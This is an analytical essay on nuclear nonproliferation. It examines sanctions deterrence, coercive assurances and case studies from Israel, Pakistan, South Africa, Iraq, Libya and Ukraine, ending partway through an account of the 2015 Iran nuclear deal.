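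Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of sanctions deters governments that depend on American trade, aid or protection from starting nuclear programmes. The governments that start anyway have little to lose, so Washington ends up imposing sanctions mainly on the states least likely to give in. North Korea and Pakistan, for example, both built bombs under sanctions. Miller considers this poor record misleading because it leaves out the governments that the threat deterred.

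An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Twenty states would each gain 5 from having a bomb. Sixteen of them depend on the United States and would lose 8 under sanctions, while the other four would lose only 2.

- Before the laws, each state puts the chance of sanctions at 25 percent. The expected loss is 2 for a dependent state and 0.5 for the others, so all 20 start programmes. If Washington then surprises them by imposing sanctions on everyone, the 16 dependent states stop. Sanctions have succeeded in 80 percent of cases.
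- After the laws, each state puts the chance at 90 percent. The expected loss for a dependent state is now 7.2, which is more than the bomb is worth, so none of the 16 starts. The other four expect to lose 1.8. They start, suffer sanctions and carry on. Sanctions have succeeded in none of the cases.

In the example, the laws cut the number of programmes from 20 to four, but someone who studied only the sanctions that Washington imposed would conclude that the laws had ruined a useful policy. South Korea and Taiwan were dependent states that started their programmes before the laws and misjudged the risk, which is why pressure could still stop them.

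Miller tested the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. The statistics in his dissertation show that, once the sanctions laws were in force, countries that relied on the United States were less likely to seek a bomb, and that the sanctions it did impose mostly failed. He attributes most of the decline in new programmes over time to the deterrent effect. In ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, on the book that grew out of this research, Matthew Fuhrmann says the book implies that there could be far more than nine nuclear powers without this effect.

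The timing is the strongest part of this evidence. Many states that depended on the United States explored the bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, even though American protection was already in place, so feeling safe probably doesn't explain their later restraint. The threat of punishment was new in the late 1970s. But other changes in the same years complicate Miller's argument. The main exporters agreed on common rules after 1975, and most states with the means to build a bomb joined the NPT. A country that could no longer buy a reprocessing plant might look exactly like one that sanctions had deterred. Lanoszka also doubts that other governments learned much from South Korea and Taiwan, because American officials had dealt with both quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan.

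If Miller is right, sanctions will deter fewer states as fewer depend on the United States. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that this is already happening. On a common index of the resources a country needs to fight a long conventional war, the United States had more than 20 percent of the world total throughout the 1960s, when it was pressing West Germany. By 2016 it had 13 percent, and China had 23 percent. American firms supplied four of the 33 nuclear power reactors that countries had begun building with foreign suppliers since 2000, while Russian and Chinese firms supplied 19. In 2014 the United States asked Vietnam for a binding promise not to enrich uranium but had to settle for a statement of intent, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors on easier terms.

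### Friends who built the bomb anyway

The United States did not carry out its threats against every friendly country. Israel built a reactor and an underground reprocessing plant at Dimona with French help. In 1963 President Kennedy warned Israel's leaders that American support would suffer if they did not let Americans inspect the site. They allowed visits but controlled what the visitors saw. In 1968 some American officials wanted to sell Israel F-4 Phantom jets only if it signed the NPT, but President Johnson sold them without that condition. In September 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding. By most accounts, Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one, and the United States would stop pressing it to sign the treaty. The American visits to Dimona ended.

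Pakistan was a harder case, because by then the new laws were in force. Carter cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's secret enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to send weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration offered $3.2 billion in economic and military aid over six years, and Congress agreed to suspend the penalties. American officials asked Pakistan not to test. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush signed the certificate every year until 1989, although American intelligence was finding more and more evidence of a weapons programme.

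In an article reviewed in the forum by Maddux and Macdonald, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller argue that the United States did not give up on nonproliferation after it tried and failed to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from building a bomb. It then asked each of them to keep the weapons untested and undeclared. Rabinowitz and Miller see this as a continuation of the same policy, because an open test would have embarrassed the United States and pushed neighbours towards bombs of their own. Brands adds that a state with a device may still need years to turn it into a weapon it can deliver in a war, so outsiders have time to limit the damage.

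Israel and Pakistan did show restraint. Israel has never announced a test, and Pakistan did not test until May 1998, about two weeks after India had tested again. Arab governments could more easily tolerate an Israeli arsenal that nobody officially acknowledged. Egypt, for example, ratified the NPT in 1981, when most of the world assumed that Israel had the bomb.

The reviewers accept most of this history but not the conclusion. Macdonald suspects that Washington would have gone further, for instance by withholding the Phantoms, if these countries had been less useful to it. Nuti prefers Rabinowitz's earlier book, which shows presidents behaving quite differently. Carter cared about the NPT and disliked making exceptions to it, whereas Nixon and Reagan were more willing to make deals. Nuti thinks the article obscures these differences by presenting a single steady policy. He concludes that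 the Cold War "clearly trumped" nonproliferation when the two conflicted.

The timing of events in Pakistan's case supports Nuti. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no bomb, and most American aid stopped. Pakistan's programme had advanced in the meantime, but it had also advanced in earlier years, when presidents still gave the certification. The larger change was that Washington no longer needed Pakistan so badly. Rabinowitz and Miller are right that American officials still cared about the programme throughout the 1980s, but those officials were not willing to put the Afghan war effort at risk over it.

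Such exceptions also weaken the deterrent that Miller describes. In the example of the 20 states, a dependent state loses 8 under sanctions and gains 5 from a bomb, so it will start a programme if it thinks the chance of sanctions is below about 63 percent. Each time a useful partner gets a waiver, other states that think they are useful lower their estimate of that chance.

India got the most generous exception, although it was not an American ally and did not hide its weapons. It tested five devices in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power. The United States immediately imposed sanctions under the Glenn Amendment but lifted most of them within a few years. In July 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civilian nuclear trade, which American law had barred because India did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Congress changed the law in 2006, and in 2008 the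 Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rules at Washington's request. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and kept the other eight available for military use. It did not sign the NPT, and on testing it promised only to continue its voluntary pause.

Nuti sees the deal as another case in which Washington put a more urgent strategic aim ahead of non-proliferation. Bush wanted India as a partner, above all because of China's growing power. Israel and Pakistan had to keep quiet about their weapons in return for American tolerance, but India had tested in public and still won access to foreign reactors and fuel, a benefit that the NPT's non-nuclear members had given up the bomb to secure. Supporters could say that India was never going to give up its weapons, so Washington lost little by recognising them. Pakistan asked for the same terms, but Washington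 refused, and China went on building reactors in Pakistan.

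## Promises to states outside an alliance: South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Ukraine

South Korea risked losing its American troops if it kept working on a bomb, but South Africa, Iraq and Libya had no American troops to lose. The United States could threaten states outside its alliances with sanctions or an attack, but to make them give up a nuclear programme, it also had to convince them that they would be spared if they did. Governments that already distrusted Washington found this hard to believe.

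### Why strong threats fail

Threats by the United States usually fail. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, cites estimates that they have worked 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how they are counted. Stronger states in general get what they demand in 36 percent of cases. The usual explanation is that the target thinks the threat is a bluff or expects to withstand the punishment. Pauly argues that many threats fail for lack of coercive assurance, the promise to withhold punishment if the target complies.

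*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the book's concluding chapter, gives an example from computer crime. In May 2017 hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. The threat was believable, since the victims had already lost their files. But the hackers gave them little reason to think that paying would get the files back, and after a week only about 300 had paid.

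Pauly calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma, an idea he set out earlier in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). Whatever a government does to make its threat more believable tends to make its promise less believable. Troops on the border show that the government is serious, but they also look like preparation for an invasion that will come even if the target complies. The target can't dismiss sanctions as a bluff once a parliament has passed them into law, but a president can't easily lift them either.

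Sometimes the target is right to be suspicious, because the other side is negotiating only to look reasonable before a war. But even a government that means to keep its promise may be unable to convince the target. Pauly gives three reasons for this and a remedy for each.

One problem is that several demands may depend on the same punishment. If sanctions cover both a nuclear programme and support for terrorism, a state that ends only the programme will still be under sanctions. The remedy is to attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that each concession brings some relief.

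Another risk is that a third party may inflict the punishment. In 1757 a French general agreed to let the British garrison of Fort William Henry leave in safety. His Native American allies, who had been counting on plunder, did not accept the terms and attacked the retreating column. Similarly, Congress may block a president's promise to lift sanctions, or an ally may launch its own air strikes. Pauly advises winning over such spoilers, compensating them or keeping them out of the talks.

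A state that gives up a secret laboratory also proves that it was cheating, and what inspectors find there may lead its adversary to demand more or to attack. The adversary can reduce the state's fear of this by showing it, in private, how much the adversary already knows.

Threats over nuclear programmes have worked more often than threats in general. Pauly counts 21 attempts against 14 countries and finds that 15, or 71 percent, won some concession. This figure is generous because it counts West Germany as a success, although threats probably did little to secure its signature on the NPT. It also counts South Africa as a success twice, although the country built bombs after its first concession and later gave them up for reasons of its own. If these three cases count as failures, the rate falls to 57 percent, still well above the usual rate for threats.

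### When a target gives in

An illustrative condition, which is not Pauly's, makes the logic easier to follow. Let *V* be the value of the weapon to the target after subtracting what it costs to build. Let *S* be the harm the punishment would do, *p* the chance of suffering it after defying the threat, and *q* the chance of suffering it anyway after complying. Defying is worth *V* − *pS* and complying is worth −*qS*, so the target complies if:

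(*p* − *q*) × *S* > *V*

Suppose the weapon is worth 4 to the target.

| Threat | *p* | *q* | *S* | (*p* − *q*) × *S* | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 70% | 10% | 10 | 6 | Complies |
| Harsher, and the target still trusts the promise | 90% | 20% | 15 | 10.5 | Complies |
| Harsher, and the target no longer trusts the promise | 90% | 70% | 15 | 3 | Defies |

The punishment in the last row is more severe than in the first row, and it is more likely to follow defiance. The target still defies, because complying would lower its risk of punishment by only 20 percentage points.

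A harsher threat does not always backfire. The target complies with the moderate threat only if *q* is below 30 percent, but it would comply with the harsher one even if *q* were as high as 63 percent. Pauly likewise finds that targets take bigger gambles to avoid worse punishments. He concedes that Iran cut back its weapons work in 2003 with almost no reassurance, soon after American troops invaded its neighbors on both sides.

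### South Africa

South Africa was already working on a nuclear bomb when Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975 to fight for the side it was trying to defeat. The United States had secretly backed South Africa's intervention there but withdrew its support when the operation became public.

In 1977 the superpowers discovered South Africa's nuclear test site in the Kalahari. The American ambassador warned of the most serious consequences for relations between the two countries, and the United States offered to show the South African government American photographs of the site. President Carter wanted to stop the test, and did not require South Africa to admit that it had planned one. He wrote on a memo that if the South Africans had to lie about their plans, "let them do so". South Africa called off the test but continued the programme in greater secrecy.

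In Pauly's view, further pressure failed because other governments wanted South Africa both to join the NPT and to end apartheid, its system of racial segregation and white rule. South Africa's leaders concluded that joining the treaty would not bring relief from sanctions. Andre Buys, who later led a working group on nuclear strategy, recalled the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

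The Reagan administration tried to separate the nuclear and political demands on South Africa. In 1981 Reagan indicated to the foreign minister, Pik Botha, that he would not press for majority rule. But in 1986 Congress overrode his veto of the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which put both demands into one law. That year an American envoy warned Botha that South Africa would get relief from the broader sanctions only if it made progress on political reform.

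Pauly's explanation is probably incomplete. Botha also told Reagan that speculation about a South African bomb was a deterrent "of major psychological value", so his government might have refused to join the treaty even if joining would have ended the sanctions. Separating the demands might also have prolonged apartheid, which Congress wanted to end, because the government could have gained relief from sanctions by giving up only its bombs.

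President F. W. de Klerk ordered South Africa's nuclear bombs dismantled in 1989. The Cold War was ending, and his government expected to lose power to the black majority and did not want it to inherit the weapons. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 but did not admit until 1993 that it had built the bombs.

### Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council kept severe sanctions on Iraq until inspectors could confirm that it had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Saddam Hussein's officials declared only what they thought the inspectors already knew about, hoping the inspections would be short. They secretly destroyed most of what they had, along with many of the records, so Iraq could no longer prove that it had largely disarmed.

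In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and talked to the inspectors. Iraqi officials assumed that he would reveal everything, so they put documents in a henhouse on his chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. At the time, the documents convinced American officials that Iraq was skilled at deception and was probably hiding more. The CIA concluded in 2004 that Iraq had genuinely been trying to reveal the truth while saving face.

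The promise of relief from sanctions was also becoming less credible. In March 1997 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. In 1998 Congress made removing Saddam official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". The inspectors left that December, and he did not let them back until 2002. By then he had little reason to think that complying would save him, and the United States invaded a few months later.

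The evidence for Saddam's thinking is unusually direct, because he recorded his meetings and American forces captured the tapes. In August 1991 he complained to advisers that he had "given them everything", even though his officials were deceiving the inspectors. He was partly to blame for American distrust, and a clearer promise from Washington might not have made him honest.

### How Libya gave up its programme

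Muammar Qaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 and soon tried to buy a finished nuclear bomb from China. When that failed, he spent three decades acquiring nuclear equipment that his scientists struggled to use. In 1986 American aircraft bombed one of his homes after Libyan-backed terrorists attacked a Berlin nightclub. In 1988 Libyan agents blew up an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The American government then wanted him out of power, which left little to negotiate about. Libya hinted in the early 1990s that it might give up the nuclear programme, but the offer met with little interest. In 1995 it stepped up its nuclear work and turned to A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuges on the black market.

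In 1998 the United States and Britain began to separate their demands on Libya, offering to suspend UN sanctions if it surrendered two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing for trial. The United States kept its own sanctions as leverage over Libya's chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. The three governments began secret talks the next month.

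After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American threats became much more believable. Qaddafi offered to help fight terrorism, but he also expanded the nuclear programme. In late 2001 or early 2002 the programme's head, Matuq Matuq, paid Khan at least $100 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges.

In early 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Qaddafi's son Seif contacted British intelligence and said that Libya wanted to clear the air about its weapons. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6 began meeting Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa. Qaddafi feared a trap, because admitting to a weapons programme could be used to justify attacking him. The Libyans asked for a non-aggression pact, but the Americans and British replied that Libya had to give up its weapons first.

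The negotiators kept the talks secret from anyone who might wreck a deal. President Bush gave the talks to the CIA because the State Department was worse at keeping secrets. John Bolton, a senior State Department official who had wanted Bush to include Libya in the "axis of evil", learned of the agreement only after Libya announced it. The Israelis did not know about the talks either. Just before the first meeting, in a Geneva hotel, the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak walked into the breakfast room where Kappes was waiting. Kappes's British colleague hurried off to send the Libyans to another floor.

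In October 2003 the CIA and MI6 stopped the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Bolton planned to announce the seizure at a press conference, but Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, kept it secret and sent Allen to tell the Libyans privately. Seif later said the secrecy had reassured his father, because governments looking for an excuse to attack would have made the seizure public.

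Libya let inspectors in within two weeks but still claimed that it wanted only nuclear power. In November Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan and Matuq discussing the enrichment programme. When the inspectors returned in December, the Libyans gave them the design for a warhead. Each time the Americans and British showed the Libyans what they knew, the Libyans admitted more.

American soldiers captured Saddam in mid-December, and Qaddafi hesitated again. He wanted to postpone the announcement and wanted assurance that he would not be next. Blair phoned him and promised that Britain and the United States would respond well if he was open about the weapons. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

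Vice President Dick Cheney and other American hawks credited the invasion of Iraq with Qaddafi's decision to give up his weapons programme. Pauly objects that the talks began before the invasion, and that Saddam's capture made Qaddafi more hesitant. But American forces were already gathering in the Gulf when Qaddafi's son Seif made contact, so fear may well have led Libya to start talking, even if reassurance secured the agreement. Qaddafi had other reasons to give in. Libya was pumping half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, a quarter of its workers were unemployed, and the weapons programme was far from producing a bomb. Most of the evidence about Qaddafi's thinking comes from Seif and from British and American officials who were proud of the agreement, and nobody knows what became of Libya's own archives.

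### Qaddafi's fall and the lessons other governments drew

The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. That June, Britain and Libya signed a letter promising not to use force against each other's territorial integrity or political independence.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Qaddafi, and his forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and the United States, Britain, France and others began bombing in March. Rebels caught and killed Qaddafi in October. Memoirs by President Obama and his advisers suggest that the 2003 agreement hardly came up when they debated whether to intervene. Obama recalls a few younger staff members worrying that an attack might convince countries like Iran they needed nuclear weapons.

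Pauly considers this a broken coercive assurance. Defenders of the intervention can answer that nobody had promised in 2003 to let Qaddafi massacre his own people, and that the rebellion had nothing to do with his old weapons programme. This is a reasonable defence of the American decision, though it is harder to reconcile with the letter Britain had signed. A ruler deciding whether to disarm cares much less about the reason for a later attack than about the chance of one. No American president can guarantee how a successor will respond to an unforeseen crisis eight years later.

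Other governments drew that lesson in public. In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make a country defenceless before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Qaddafi for having packed up his nuclear equipment and handed it to the West. Both governments would have been suspicious anyway, and North Korea had already tested two bombs. Iran still accepted limits on its programme in 2015. Pauly thinks it did so partly because the United States had become better at making its promises believable. Libya's programme was also so weak that it probably would not have produced a bomb in time to save Qaddafi.

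North Korea had also been disappointed by American promises. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme and eventually dismantle it. In return, the United States promised heavy fuel oil, two power reactors less suited to making weapons material, and steps towards normal relations. It also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons. The freeze lasted eight years, and the larger reactors that North Korea stopped building could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs. But neither side kept all its promises, and each could use the other's failures to justify its own. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress a few weeks after it was signed, the oil often came late, and nobody ever finished the new reactors. North Korea secretly pursued uranium enrichment. American officials confronted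 it about the enrichment in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the NPT.

### Promises not to use nuclear weapons

A negative security assurance is a promise not to use nuclear weapons against a state that has none. Unlike a coercive assurance, it need not be part of a threat. A positive security assurance is a promise to help a state that is attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. The NPT contains no negative assurance. Instead, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised in 1968 only to seek action by the Security Council, where each had a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear member of the treaty with nuclear weapons.

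The United States gave a negative assurance in 1978. All five nuclear-weapon states made similar declarations in April 1995, just before the conference that extended the NPT indefinitely. China's declaration has no conditions, but the other four made an exception for a non-nuclear state that joins a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies. In 2010 the United States limited its promise to NPT members that, in its judgment, keep their nonproliferation obligations.

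Most of these declarations are political statements that a government can revise when it rewrites its nuclear doctrine. The nuclear powers have made some of them legally binding in protocols to regional nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties, but they have not all ratified every protocol. Even a binding promise of this kind covers only nuclear attack, so it does not protect a country from a neighbour with a much larger conventional army.

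### The weapons on Ukraine's soil

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads in Ukraine and more than 2,000 smaller ones for battlefield use. Only Russia and the United States had more. The smaller weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992. That month Ukraine promised to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, as did Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had also inherited Soviet weapons.

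Ukraine had the missiles, the bombers and the bases, and many of the officers there had sworn loyalty to it. But Moscow kept the launch codes and the command system, so the government in Kyiv could not order a launch, though it might have been able to prevent one. Kyiv still insisted that it owned the weapons as an heir to the Soviet Union, and parliament formally claimed them in July 1993. The claim gave Ukraine bargaining power, partly because the warheads contained uranium worth a lot of money.

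The United States and Russia pressed Ukraine to give the weapons up. In January 1994 the three presidents agreed on terms. Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations, and the United States would help pay for dismantling the missiles. Ukraine also wanted protection against Russia. It joined the NPT on 5 December 1994 and received written promises in Budapest the same day.

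### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

In the Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders. They also promised not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter, and not to use economic pressure to make it serve their interests. They repeated their negative security assurances. They agreed to seek immediate help for Ukraine from the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons, and to consult if a question arose about any of these commitments. Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar memorandums.

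The Budapest Memorandum did not commit any country to defend Ukraine, and it set no penalty for violations. American negotiators chose the word "assurances" because they used "guarantees" for the commitment to NATO allies, which they were not offering Ukraine. The Ukrainian and Russian versions, though, use words that mean "guarantees". The US Senate never voted on the memorandum. Ukrainian officials knew it was weaker than they wanted but signed because nothing better was available. The last warheads left Ukraine for Russia in 1996.

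Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for consultations under the memorandum. The American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris in March, but Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, did not attend. President Putin suggested that the overthrow of Ukraine's president had created a new state, to which Russia had promised nothing. Lavrov later argued that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, but the memorandum also explicitly covers borders and the use of force.

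On 19 February 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky again called for consultations and said that if they failed, Ukraine would have every right to doubt the decisions of 1994. Russia invaded five days later, breaking the memorandum. The United States and Britain kept to its terms. They sent weapons and imposed sanctions but did not send troops to fight, which they had never promised to do. Pauly lists Ukraine among the victims of broken coercive assurances. The case is unusual because one of the states that pressed Ukraine to disarm was also the one it most needed protection from.

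### Whether Ukraine could have kept a usable arsenal

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons. He correctly predicted that Russia would one day try to take back territory, that Ukraine would be unable to match Russia's army, and that no Western country would guarantee Ukraine's security. Ukraine also had some of what it needed to maintain a nuclear arsenal, including uranium mines, nuclear scientists and one of the world's largest missile factories. Its bombers had cruise missiles that could have reached Russian cities.

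In *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Japan Up Close, 2023), Lanoszka grants that no country with nuclear weapons has suffered an attack like the one on Ukraine, but points out that Ukraine "never had a proper nuclear deterrent". It would have had to replace or bypass the Russian controls on the weapons. Soviet engineers had built its long-range missiles to reach the United States, not a country next door. Warheads also need regular maintenance and eventually replacement, but Ukraine had no warhead factory, enrichment plant or test site.

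In *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), the historian Mariana Budjeryn argues that with enough time and money, Ukraine could probably have taken control of some of the nuclear weapons it inherited and built the industry to maintain them. She therefore rejects both of the usual accounts, that Ukraine foolishly gave away a working deterrent and that its weapons were worthless. Ukraine's leaders considered taking control of the weapons but decided against it. The economy was collapsing, with prices rising about a hundredfold in 1993 alone, and the country needed Western aid, Russian fuel and diplomatic recognition. Budjeryn also thinks the NPT mattered, because it had no category for a state that inherited nuclear weapons. Keeping them would have made Ukraine an outlaw from the start of its independence, when its leaders wanted to be accepted as Europeans.

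Debs and Monteiro's theory supports the same conclusion, since a stronger enemy can attack a weak state before its weapons are ready. Ukraine would have needed a year or more to gain control of its arsenal, and much longer to be able to maintain it. Russian officers were still serving at some of the bases, and Washington was on Moscow's side. So although Mearsheimer was right about the danger, Ukraine probably could not have followed his advice. Holding out for a better promise was more realistic, though it is unclear whether the United States would have given one.

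### The search for a stronger promise in 2026

Ukraine now wants a security guarantee rather than more assurances. In October 2024 Zelensky said he had told Donald Trump that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or NATO membership. He then explained that Ukraine was not seeking nuclear weapons. The United States is offering guarantees outside NATO instead. Meduza's *Zelensky questions whether Kyiv and Washington mean the same thing* (2026) reports that Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and one of his negotiators, said in November 2026 that Russia had been persuaded to accept guarantees based on Article 5, NATO's promise of collective defence.

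Zelensky publicly asked the US to clarify what an "Article 5-like" guarantee would mean (Euronews, *Zelenskyy asks US to clarify Article 5-like guarantee*, 2026). It was unclear whether foreign troops would be stationed in Ukraine and how allies would respond to another attack (RBC-Ukraine, *Zelenskyy questions US understanding of NATO-style security guarantees*). Kushner said that any guarantee would go to Congress and must be unlikely ever to be used, while Kyiv said it had not yet seen a written commitment (Zoria, *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*, 2026).

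The talks have since become more specific. On 30 November Zelensky met General Alexus Grynkewich, the American commander of NATO's forces in Europe, in Kyiv to discuss options for guarantees. Davyd Arakhamia, one of Ukraine's negotiators, said afterwards that the American offer was "much clearer", according to Reuters' *Ukraine's Zelensky Discusses Security Guarantees With Top Nato Commander* (2026). On 4 December European, Ukrainian and NATO officials reviewed the guarantees with the American envoys and called on Russia to agree to a date for talks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation* (2026).

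Congress did not vote on the promise made to Ukraine in 1994. A vote on the new one would make it harder for a later president to disown. The main dispute is over troops. Zelensky says that Ukraine will need foreign soldiers on its territory after the war. Russia opposes them, along with any other NATO presence, according to *Расторгнуть контакт* (Рублев and Фенин, 2026). If Lanoszka is right that allies judge a guarantee mainly by the troops behind it, Ukraine would have good reason to doubt a guarantee without troops, even if its wording matched Article 5.

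## The Iran nuclear deal of 2015: what was exchanged

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to put most of its centrifuges in storage in return for relief from sanctions. The seven governments took more than a decade to reach this agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran accepted it even though it had no great-power protector and its leaders had seen Qaddafi killed after Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program.

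### From Natanz to the oil embargo

In August 2002 satellite images showed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz and probably a heavy-water plant at Arak. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such reactors are good at making plutonium, so Iran seemed to be preparing to make both enriched uranium and plutonium for bombs. Iran was also designing a bomb. Pauly describes a secret project, the AMAD Plan, with a budget of $100 million for five warheads. Iran shut the project down in late 2003, when American troops were in two neighbouring countries, and suspended enrichment while it talked to Britain, France and Germany.

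The Bush administration stayed out of those talks and insisted that Iran not enrich uranium at all. The Europeans could offer trade, but they could not promise that the United States would accept the result. Iran was enriching again by January 2006. The IAEA had already found violations of Iran's safeguards agreement, and in February its board reported the matter to the UN Security Council, as the Congressional Research Service recounts.

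The six powers wanted different things from Iran. The United States had pushed since 2003 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, while the Europeans preferred to hold referral back as a threat. Russia was building Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, and China bought Iranian oil. The first UN sanctions, in December 2006, covered only trade and finance linked to the nuclear programme, and Russia and China weakened the next round. Their position hardened after September 2009, when the world learned of a second hidden enrichment plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow. In June 2010 the Security Council banned most sales of heavy weapons to Iran and ordered financial restrictions. Its resolution also linked Iran's oil revenue to the nuclear programme, which gave the European Union grounds to stop buying Iranian oil in 2012. That year Europe also cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system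 that banks use for international payments.

Meanwhile, under American law, foreign banks that dealt with Iran's main banks risked being shut out of the United States. These "secondary" sanctions worked even in countries whose governments disliked them, because few banks would give up access to the United States to do business with Iran. Iran's crude oil exports halved between 2011 and 2013, its economy shrank by 9 percent between 2012 and 2014, and inflation reached 40 percent. The sanctions clearly contributed to this damage, though bad management at home accounted for some of it.

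### Letting Iran enrich

Iran had spent two decades learning to enrich uranium and was not going to stop. In 2006 the six powers said a final settlement might allow Iran an enrichment plant, but only if it suspended enrichment first, and Iran refused. President Obama offered talks without preconditions in 2009 but achieved little. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, was interested in a plan to exchange enriched uranium for reactor fuel, but backed away when rivals at home called him weak.

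American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in the summer of 2012. The following June, Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on getting sanctions lifted, and in August the Americans offered to consider very limited enrichment under close monitoring. In November 2013 Iran and six powers announced an interim agreement. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent, diluted uranium it had enriched to 20 percent, and installed no new centrifuges. In return, it got access to $7 billion of its frozen money. According to the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, the final settlement would include a "mutually defined enrichment programme", so the six powers had now accepted Iranian enrichment in principle. The negotiators extended their deadline twice and finished in Vienna on 14 July 2015.

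### What Iran gave up, and for how long

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) counts most of its limits from Implementation Day, which fell on 16 January 2016.

| Limit | Duration | Would have ended |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest type | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Only small-scale testing of advanced centrifuges with uranium | 10 years | January 2026 |
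| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No uranium at Fordow | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No reprocessing and no new heavy-water reactors | 15 years | January 2031 |
| IAEA monitoring of centrifuge rotors | 20 years | January 2036 |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
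| No work on the design of a nuclear explosive | No end date | |

Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, according to the United States Institute of Peace. The 1,044 that stayed at Fordow could not enrich uranium. Iran stored the surplus machines at Natanz under IAEA monitoring and could use them only as spares. It also had to cut its stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kg. *Understanding the Iran Deal* (2017), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, puts the earlier stockpile at 10,000 kg. The remaining 300 kg contains about 7 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of what a bomb needs.

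Iran agreed to remove the core vessel of its unfinished reactor at Arak and fill the vessel's openings with concrete. The replacement design would produce about 850 grams of plutonium-239 in each 250-day fuel cycle, at a purity of 78 percent. Weapons-grade plutonium is more than 90 percent pure. Iran also promised to send all the reactor's used fuel abroad for as long as the reactor ran, which would leave Iran nothing to reprocess.

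Inspectors could visit Natanz daily and use instruments that measured enrichment continuously. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the IAEA wider access. The hardest question was how to handle suspicious buildings that Iran had not declared. The IAEA would first explain its concern and ask for access. If they could not agree within 14 days, a commission of the eight participants (the seven governments and the EU) had seven more days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the Americans and Europeans could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Opponents disliked the possible 24-day wait. Iran would struggle to remove every trace of uranium in that time, but could much more easily remove computers or equipment that had never touched any.

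### How the limits produced a year

According to an RFE/RL report on the April 2015 framework, American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time was then two to three months and that the deal would extend it to at least a year for ten years. The main limits on centrifuges and uranium together produced this extension.

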